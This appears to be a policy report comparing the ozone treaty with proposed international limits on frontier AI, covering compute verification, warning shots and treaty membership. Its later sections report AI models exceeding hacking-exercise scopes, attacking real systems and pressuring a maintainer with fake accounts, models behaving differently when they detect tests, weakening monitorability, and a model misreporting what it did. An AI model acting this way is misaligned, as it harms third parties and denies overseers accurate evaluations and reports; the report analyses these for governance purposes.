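The main objection to the precedent is that ozone was much easier to deal with than AI. When Dlal praised the treaty on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, a reader replied that ozone depletion was "an exceptionally easy problem to solve". The reader wrote that a few companies made CFCs in a small number of plants, and that the chemicals were simple to replace. Another comment pointed out that only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI, too.

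The table compares the two cases on seven features that could make a technology easier to restrict.

| Feature | CFCs in 1974 | CFCs in 1987 | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Cheap for sprays, lacking for most refrigeration | Promising compounds, but years of testing ahead | Specialised systems for some tasks; no proven safer equivalent of general models |
| Producers | One or two dozen large companies | Similar, with growing competition from developing countries | A handful of leading companies, in the United States and China |
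| Economic weight | A small industry supplying much larger ones | Sales of about $2.4 billion a year | Well over $100 billion a year for chips alone |
| Military value | Useful, but no advantage over rivals | The same; halons escaped any cuts | A possible advantage over rivals |
| Agreement on the science | A new theory and no measured loss | A joint assessment, though the cause of the hole was unproven | Wide concern, but no agreed forecast |
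| Checking compliance | Industry's own figures | Yearly reports to the treaty's secretariat | Large data centres are visible; small ones and research are not |
| Leverage through trade | None in use | Trade bans against non-members | A few companies in allied countries control the best chips |

AI has as few producers as CFCs did, or fewer. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. Scher estimates that about three factories worldwide make the most important component. CFCs also had few producers, but they had many users. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Andersen counted 240 industrial sectors that relied on ozone-depleting substances, each with its own reasons to keep or drop them.

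The economic gap is large, but Scher's illustration exaggerates it. He compared a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, which is 400 times as much, but the first figure is a year's sales and the second is the value of a company. DuPont's sales and market share in 1988 imply that world CFC sales were about $2.4 billion a year. Nvidia sold about $130 billion of products in the year to January 2025, more than 50 times as much, or about 20 times after inflation. Scher's own rough guess of one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 30 times, is reasonable.

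The difference in how much individual companies depend on the product may matter more. CFCs brought in about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could stop selling them and stay in business. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their most advanced models.

The biggest difference between ozone-depleting substances and AI is their military value. Andersen said that every weapons system in every armed force depended on ozone-depleting substances, for uses from fire protection in tanks to cleaning guidance systems. But an army that used halons had no advantage over one that used an equally effective fire suppressant, whereas AI can give one side an advantage over another. According to Miotti, the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours.

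Scher replies that a nuclear weapon helps the country that owns it, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would kill its makers too, so no government should want one. If governments believed that, the military objection to a ban would largely disappear. They would still want systems just below the dangerous level, though, and Scher himself says that nobody knows where that level is, comparing the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog.

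Scientific agreement is harder to compare. AI executives have been much franker about the danger than DuPont's chairman was in early 1988. Miotti notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But scientists in 1987 could estimate how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy, though their estimates kept changing. There is no accepted way to estimate how much a given amount of AI training adds to the risk of catastrophe.

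A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage over the ban on CFCs, because nobody has a superintelligence yet. Under Scher's plan, people could keep using the models they already have, so they wouldn't have to replace anything, but they would give up future benefits that may be very large. The difficulty would be finding a substitute. A good CFC substitute did the same job without the chlorine, whereas the abilities that make general AI useful are also what could make it dangerous.

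### How to check a limit on training

Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were common in 2025, uses about as much as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town. Scher's plan would require owners to put any cluster more powerful than about eight H100s, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000, in a facility that inspectors can monitor. He thinks finding smaller clusters would be much harder.

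Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, and Scher describes three methods, all at an early stage of research:

- Chips could report their own work, but a government that owned them might tamper with them.
- Inspectors could divide the chips into small groups with slow connections between them. To train a large model, the groups must exchange updates after every step, which slow connections would make impractical. Answering users' questions needs far less communication.
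- Owners could keep records of their computations, and inspectors could repeat a small sample to see whether the results match.

A simple calculation shows how the size of a cluster relates to a limit on training:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. The second column below shows the time needed to reach MAGIC's proposed limit of 10^24 operations. The third shows the time needed to reach the same capability if better methods cut the required computation by two-thirds each year for five years.

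| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time for the same capability five years later |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 years | 15 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 3 hours |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 3 minutes |

An eight-chip cluster is harmless at first, but as training methods improve, five years later it could produce in two weeks the kind of AI the limit was meant to prevent. The CFC negotiators did not face this problem, because a tonne of CFC-11 does not become more destructive as chemists improve their methods. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw the problem for AI and proposed lowering the limit over time. Scher's plan would address it by also banning research into better training methods. He calls the difficulty of verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

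### What regulation made easier

The rules produced some of the features that made the ozone problem look easy. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout*, an essay on climate policy, observes that people who dismiss the treaty as an easy case mostly claim that alternatives were already available. In her Your Undivided Attention interview, Solomon called it an "urban myth" that companies had substitutes ready.

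The history largely supports them. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) says that DuPont called alternatives technically impossible for years, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the treaty. This account is slightly oversimplified. DuPont had identified possible substitutes by 1980, but only the prospect of limits on CFCs made them worth developing. Other industries also moved quickly once they expected limits. Andersen recalled that carmakers and their partners developed commercial machines for recycling refrigerant within a year, and that sales of the equipment reached a billion dollars the year after.

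Still, part of the job was easy. Solomon said in 2025 that spray cans accounted for 75 per cent of world CFC use when the hole appeared, a figure that is far too high. According to industry figures, spray cans made up about 35 per cent of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in 1981, and Andersen gave 30 per cent for all CFCs in 1987. Even at 30 per cent, giving up sprays would have achieved three fifths of the 50 per cent cut that governments agreed on that year.

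The treaty also created the annual reports and the trade leverage, and governments had paid for much of the research that brought scientists together. Policy therefore improved four of the seven features, but it did not shrink the industry, reduce the number of producers or change the chemicals' military value.

Rules on AI could bring similar improvements. Chipmakers have little reason to build chips that can prove what they have been used for until a government requires it. Solomon gave the example of the American Clean Air Act of 1970, which demanded a 90 per cent cut in several pollutants from new cars. The industry's leaders told Congress that this was impossible, but a General Motors engineer privately told a committee aide that the company could build a clean car if ordered to. The industry met the target somewhat late.

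Regulation can give companies a reason to look for a safer kind of general AI, but it is less certain that one can be built. The engineers could measure whether an exhaust was clean, and a chemist can test whether a new refrigerant contains chlorine, but no comparable test can show that a system far more capable than people would stay under control. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for the safer designs they hope for, and expect those designs to be less capable and less attractive commercially.

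### Which parts of the treaty could be copied

The treaty's revisable limits are the easiest part to imitate on paper. Andersen calls the approach "start and strengthen". An AI treaty could limit training computation and let a qualified majority lower the limit without a new round of ratification. But reviews every four years or so would be far too slow, because AI changes substantially within months.

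A modest start would also achieve less for AI than it did for ozone. Halving CFC emissions prevents roughly half of the new damage, so even a weak limit was worth having. If the main danger from AI comes from the first system that nobody can control, a limit set too high might prevent none of it. That is a reason to begin with a freeze at the current level, and possibly to accept Scher's view that governments should stop well before the line.

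*AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, recommends the model of the 2015 climate agreement, in which countries make voluntary commitments and update them regularly. Governments would find this model easier to accept, but it lacks two of the Montreal Protocol's most useful features: the power to tighten limits for every member and penalties for countries that stay outside.

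The treaty's expert panels would be harder to copy for AI than they look. Andersen chose people from organisations that had already decided to protect the ozone layer, because their own success depended on finding alternatives. One head of the halon committee also chaired the body that set American fire protection standards, so each time an alternative became available, he could have that body stop approving halon for that use. An AI panel would need people who understand the most advanced systems, most of whom work for companies that profit from building them. It would also need access to trade secrets and permission for competitors to work together. The auditors under the White House accord are no substitute, because the companies, not governments, hire them.

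Payments helped bring developing countries into the ozone treaty. By 2023 the Multilateral Fund had paid out more than $4 billion, according to *Lessons from Ozone*. The extra cost of making refrigerators without CFCs was fairly easy to calculate, but nobody can calculate the cost of giving up a superintelligence. Wasil and colleagues point to a different approach, in which the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. An AI treaty could offer access to safe models and chips, and MAGIC would share its scientific discoveries with all members. That might satisfy most countries, but the United States and China could build advanced AI themselves, and each would care more about proof that the other was complying.

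Trade limits look promising because so few companies control the supply of advanced chips. But they give a country an incentive to join a treaty only if joining restores its access. Export controls meant to slow a rival regardless of what it does about safety give it no reason to accept limits. China also makes its own AI chips, though they are fewer and less efficient, and every year of controls gives it more reason to improve them. The ozone treaty's trade limits had a similar weakness with China and India.

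Some proposals for AI go well beyond trade measures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft agreement that includes sanctions and asset restrictions. If those fail, states may conduct limited cyber and military operations under the agreement against facilities developing superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol's harshest penalty is suspending a member's rights, so it is no precedent for enforcement by force. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

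### How many countries would have to join

The measures are this severe because a single country outside an AI treaty might cause a catastrophe. The ozone treaty could start with members that accounted for two thirds of consumption because ozone damage depends on total emissions. If countries responsible for 90 per cent of emissions stop emitting, about 90 per cent of the new damage stops, provided production does not move elsewhere.

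Suppose instead that n projects are trying to build superintelligence, and that each has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows what happens if a treaty stops nine of ten such projects.

| Chance per project | Ten projects | One project | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
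| 90% | Almost 100% | 90% | 10% |

An incomplete AI treaty would work almost as well as an incomplete ozone treaty if each AI project is fairly unlikely to end in disaster. But if almost any superintelligence would be fatal, as MIRI believes, stopping nine projects out of ten would achieve very little, so the treaty would need nearly complete membership from the start. The Montreal Protocol did not start with nearly complete membership, and did not need to because of how ozone is lost.

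## 2021 to 2026: Late discovery and luck as a precedent for AI risk

People who see the ozone case as a near miss can accept that treaties work, but they worry about what came before the negotiations. Industry had sold CFCs for 44 years before anyone worked out where the gases ended up, the low spring readings at Halley were discovered partly by chance, and the severity of the damage depended on chemistry that nobody had considered.

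On this view, AI might do serious harm before anyone looks in the right place, and people might discover it only by accident. Governments would have to respond to the harm but could not choose how fast or severe it was. Even someone confident that governments can agree once they see a danger would therefore have a reason to support acting on theory and paying for monitoring early.

### How long a response takes, and how long there is

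Two intervals decide whether a response comes in time: from the first warning to effective limits, and from first use to irreversible harm. They start at different moments, so the delay between first use and first warning matters as well:

margin = H − W − R

H is the number of years from first use to the harm, W from first use to the first warning, and R from that warning to effective limits. If the margin, H − (W + R), is negative, the limits come too late.

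For CFCs, W was about 44 years, from 1930 to 1974. R was 13 years counting to the 1987 treaty, or 22 years counting to the end of production in developed countries in 1996. The table applies both values of R to every case.

| Case | H | W | Margin if R = 13 | Margin if R = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: Antarctic hole, about 1979 | 49 | 44 | −8 | −17 |
| CFCs: Arctic hole in a cold year, 2011 | 81 | 44 | +24 | +15 |
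| CFCs: two thirds of all ozone lost, 2065 | 135 | 44 | +78 | +69 |
| 5% bromine: Antarctic hole, about 1970 | 40 | 44 | −17 | −26 |
| All bromine: Antarctic hole, about 1948 | 18 | 44 | −39 | −48 |
| AI: short forecast, 2030 | 8 | 1 | −6 | −15 |
| AI: long forecast, 2040 | 18 | 1 | +4 | −5 |

The CFC rows support reading the history as either successful regulation or a narrow escape. The treaty came too late to prevent the Antarctic hole, but decades before the far worse losses in the simulations. The bromine rows use the earlier rough dates for replacing some or all of the chlorine with bromine. In those rows, chemists still give their warning in 1974, though severe damage might have started the search sooner.

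For AI, the table dates first use to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the warning to May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. The short forecast comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in November 2026 that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. The long one comes from the researcher Ege Erdil, who that month gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029.

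Patel and Erdil were forecasting what AI will be able to do, not predicting a disaster in that year. Their dates are best treated as the earliest at which an uncontrollable system might exist. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did estimate the risk of disaster, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. On that estimate, the irreversible harm will probably not happen within ten years, and it may never happen.

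AI has one advantage over CFCs in that the warning came early. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines that could design better machines and whether people could keep them under control. But starting the count in 1965 would not improve the margin, because R would grow by as much as W shrank. There is still no such treaty after 61 years.

Governments could move faster than they did over CFCs. They adopted the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the British paper on the ozone hole, but they adopted two conventions within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion. Those conventions only obliged countries to report nuclear accidents and help one another, which costs much less than giving up a product. If governments took 28 months again, a shock in December 2026 would lead to a treaty in about April 2029, less than a year before 2030. A shock that cut the response from 13 years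 to two or three could therefore decide the outcome under the short forecast, which is why some people who worry about AI put their hopes in a warning shot.

### What turns a crisis into an agreement

The term "warning shot" has no settled definition. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list from a research project on the future of AI, gives one definition under which a warning shot must be a global catastrophe. It uses "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, and includes the ozone hole among its examples. This report uses "warning shot" more broadly, to include events that do little harm.

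Comparing the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl with the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that help a crisis produce an international agreement:

- an existing body that can bring governments together and draft a treaty
- a clear cause
- harm that crosses borders
- governments whose interests roughly agree
- a remedy that is ready to use

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 released too little radiation to cause measurable harm. It changed American rules but led to no treaty. Chernobyl spread fallout across Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed, drafted the conventions that followed. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and its origin is still in dispute. The resulting pandemic agreement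 took more than three years to negotiate and does not include the United States.

Five conditions drawn from so few famous cases can be made to fit almost any outcome. When governments signed the ozone treaty in 1987, two of the five were largely missing: scientists had not proved that CFCs caused the hole, and companies had few finished substitutes. The list is therefore more useful for deciding what to prepare than for forecasting.

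In 2026, no international body has the standing in AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in nuclear power. Chatham House argues that the United States has no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept inspections that expose confidential models. It advises preparing before a crisis by drafting treaty texts, agreeing which risks are unacceptable, and giving government AI institutes a formal role in emergencies. Governments had made some of these preparations for ozone through the Vienna Convention, and had already agreed to negotiate a protocol when they learned of the ozone hole.

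### The case against waiting for a warning shot

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development object to hoping for a disaster at all, and also doubt that one would help. If an AI system controlling hospital equipment chose to let several thousand intensive-care patients die, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, while relatives might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest. An event warns only people who already have some idea of what it would mean, so campaigners would have to do just as much persuading beforehand as they would without a disaster.

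Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), both of MIRI, argue in *Will there be warning shots?* that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that people could survive and learn from, so any survivable disaster would come from a much weaker system. AI companies could then use the disaster to argue for better AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, a company might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

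The damage from CFCs grew with the amount of chlorine in the air, so scientists could infer a good deal about what more chlorine would do from the loss they measured in 1985. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such gradual increase with AI. As they put it, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. If they are right, small harms from AI are a poor guide to the catastrophe they predict. If more capable systems instead cause steadily larger accidents, AI would resemble ozone much more closely and warning shots would be likely.

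They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer mostly retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Ozone researchers, like NASA's engineers, could trace the cause, because they could fly into the hole and measure the chemical responsible.

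Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as an example of how governments respond to a shock. Before the pandemic, some experts had warned about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Whether or not such experiments had anything to do with COVID-19, the pandemic was an obvious occasion to ban them, but by August 2025 governments had done little to restrict them worldwide.

But an event can also lead to a policy largely unrelated to it. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease as an example. The disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, yet opposition to genetically modified crops rose by more than ten percentage points in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, and national bans led to an effective moratorium in the European Union. Yudkowsky and Soares cite another example, the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of September 2001. In both cases, people who already wanted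 the policy were ready to use the event to promote it. So a minor AI accident might lead to strict limits if enough officials already wanted them.

### Concern without a disaster

Others reply that concern about AI is already rising without a catastrophe, and that governments may not need one to act. Politicians could often wait for the first accident when a technology threatened other people. An AI system that nobody can control would threaten politicians too, so they have a personal reason to act once they understand the danger. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

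Events in 2026 give this reply some support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Britain, like the United States, had a bill to ban superintelligent AI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot", which implies there has already been at least one. *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026) also called for an immediate response to existing warning signs.

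But none of this has yet produced a binding limit. In the ozone case, concern based on theory alone ended most CFC sprays in the United States but did not limit the use of CFCs in refrigeration. The test for AI will be whether governments accept limits that require them to give up something they want.

A small trial of the idea came in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise, and had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts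 to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) called the incident serious but said it had caused no real-world harm.

The cause was unusually clear, because AISI had a record of what the model did. AISI also responded quickly. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. But these were changes to testing, and no government limited AI development because of the incident. An event without victims may be too mild to prompt such limits. Even after the Antarctic hole was discovered, DuPont did not change its position until scientists found ozone losses over populated countries.

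### Measuring the air and testing a model

Ozone scientists had to deal with faulty instruments and human error, but taking measurements did not change ozone levels. An AI model, by contrast, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

AI models now commonly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. They found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models.

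A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a model would misbehave in some share of cases, but that in a fraction q of those cases it notices the test and behaves well:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − q)

If testers see misbehaviour in 2 per cent of runs, the true rate depends heavily on q.

| q | True rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 43% | 3.5% |
| 96% | 50% |

The last two rows use the published percentages only to show the scale of the problem. A model that considers that it might be in a test may behave no differently, and if this awareness does change its behavior, the change may be for the worse. Cheema objects that Anthropic published neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether a good test result needs a small correction or a very large one.

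The same doubt affects comparisons between models. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models noticed the test. Ozone researchers had a similar problem in telling a real change from a drifting instrument, and Farman's team solved it by running a second instrument next to the first. A second AI test does not help much if the model also recognises it as a test.

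Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, commonly by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that make this possible and reports that many are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Ozone monitoring also had setbacks, but from the 1950s to the 1980s the instruments generally improved and ozone became no harder to measure.

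Testing an AI model can cause the harm the test is meant to detect, as the AISI incident nearly did. Four earlier cases were pure accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told Claude models that they had no internet access, when a configuration error had connected them. The models broke into real third parties' systems.

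The fourth of these cases closely resembles the late discovery of the ozone hole. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The company noticed only in August, while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that its search had missed a set of transcripts. These recorded a break-in from January 2026. As with the readings at Halley, the evidence was already in storage, and someone found it while working on something else. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

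The delay was about seven months, compared with roughly three years at Halley, but it was no shorter relative to the time available. The three years at Halley were about 10 per cent of the time between 1982 and the year when an Arctic hole would have opened without the treaty. Seven months is about 15 per cent of the four years from January 2026 to Patel's date of 2030.

### Who controls the measurements

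Government agencies and universities measured ozone, and the chemical companies could not stop them from publishing, as ICI found when it objected to Farman's paper. In AI, the developers hold most of the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's safety case on behalf of METR. Their paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that the company could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they relied entirely on the company's own report, and they expect different terms for later reviews.

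A developer can also weaken its own monitoring. In August 2026, Bilge, who writes for the campaign group ControlAI, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judged whether its models were too dangerous (*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the highest level on its scale.

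Even so, AI developers look for danger far earlier than the makers of CFCs did. A month after that report, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) says the tests showed that the model could exceed a user's instructions and then give an inaccurate account of what it had done. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

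No CFC producer ever withheld a product because of its possible effects on the stratosphere, since none had asked about those effects before 1972. Governments also test AI, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 advanced systems that the institute has studied since its creation in 2023. This is good evidence against the strongest form of the near-miss argument, in which nobody is looking for the danger. The remaining worry is that models can increasingly recognise the tests, and that a company under commercial pressure decides what counts as a pass.

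### Which harms people could undo

Nobody can retrieve CFCs once they have escaped, but the ozone layer recovers as the chlorine clears. The damage starts and ends slowly, though it is permanent for people who develop cancer in the meantime.

Harm from AI divides more sharply into reversible and irreversible. If a model runs on a company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 on the government's orders. Once a company has published a model's files, it cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have kept a copy. If a system escaped human control and could defend itself, people might never regain control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers reversible and irreversible threats under separate headings, though it concludes that the company's safeguards would probably work against both.

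It is sensible to wait for less proof when the harm can't be reversed. Suppose a danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real, scientists need one year to find out, and limits would cost 10 units in that year. If the danger would cause a loss of 30 units and then stop, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 30 = 6 units, so it is better to wait. If the loss would continue at 30 units a year for ten years whatever anyone did, the expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 300 = 60 units, and limits are clearly better.

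In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences advised waiting, on reasoning much like that in the first case, and its advice was defensible given what it knew. The same advice would be much harder to defend for bromine, or for an AI system that people could not switch off. But one has to know which kind of harm is coming before the evidence is in. Most AI failures so far have been reversible, which is weak evidence about whether the failure that most concerns MIRI would be.

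### Do people pick the precedent that suits them?

The ozone case offers both a hopeful lesson and a worrying one, so people may choose the one that fits what they already think about AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that writers use the comparison for several purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failed policies, and open ambitious proposals to discussion by showing that governments once took similar ones seriously. Hatz set out to map these lessons and judge their value, not to test whether writers chose the comparison because of opinions they already held.

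The evidence here on that point is only anecdotal. Some errors in retellings of the ozone story favour the teller's point. In its list of warning signs, AI Impacts says the ozone hole led to the Vienna Convention, but governments had adopted the convention before they heard of the hole. The Center for Humane Technology's error about who signed in Montreal makes the world look more united than it was. These could equally be ordinary mistakes.

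Worry about AI does not reliably go with the near-miss reading either. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's Aaron Scher are among the most worried, and both use the treaty as evidence that limits are possible. They need to convince people both that the danger is urgent and that something can be done, so each reading is useful at a different point in their argument. A writer's choice of reading seems to depend more on what they want to persuade people of than on how worried they are. A proper test would give randomly chosen readers one version of the history or the other and ask them about AI before and after they read it.

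### How far one case should move an estimate

How far one success should raise an estimate of how often governments succeed depends on how much other evidence someone already has. Suppose a person thinks that governments limit such dangers in time with probability m, and that this belief rests on evidence worth n cases. After one more case, the estimate should become

new estimate = (m × n + w × s) ÷ (n + w)

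Here s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight of the new case, from 0 if it is irrelevant to 1 if it is fully comparable. The table starts from an estimate of 20 per cent and adds one success.

| Strength of earlier belief (n) | Ozone fully comparable (w = 1) | Ozone a quarter as relevant (w = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 47% | 29% |
| 10 cases | 27% | 22% |
| 50 cases | 22% | 20% |

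Someone who has thought little about the matter may reasonably change their mind a good deal, but someone who knows the history of arms control and thinks AI differs from CFCs in important ways should change their mind very little.

Choosing between the two readings changes the formula's result by about three or four percentage points if n is 10 and the ozone case is fully comparable, and by less than one if ozone is only a quarter as relevant. People who favour the success reading would set s at 1, which gives 27 per cent in the fully comparable case. Those who think luck played a large part might say that governments would act in time in only six of ten reruns of history from 1930, and set s at 0.6, which gives 24 per cent.

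Even these figures are probably too favorable to the case, since people remember the Montreal Protocol because it succeeded. The historical record also cannot include a failure that caused human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

The details of a case can be stronger evidence than its outcome. Governments' one success with the ozone layer is weak evidence about AI, but the seven-month gap in Anthropic's search suggests that late discovery is already happening. Someone should check the stored records sooner, regardless of how often treaties succeed.
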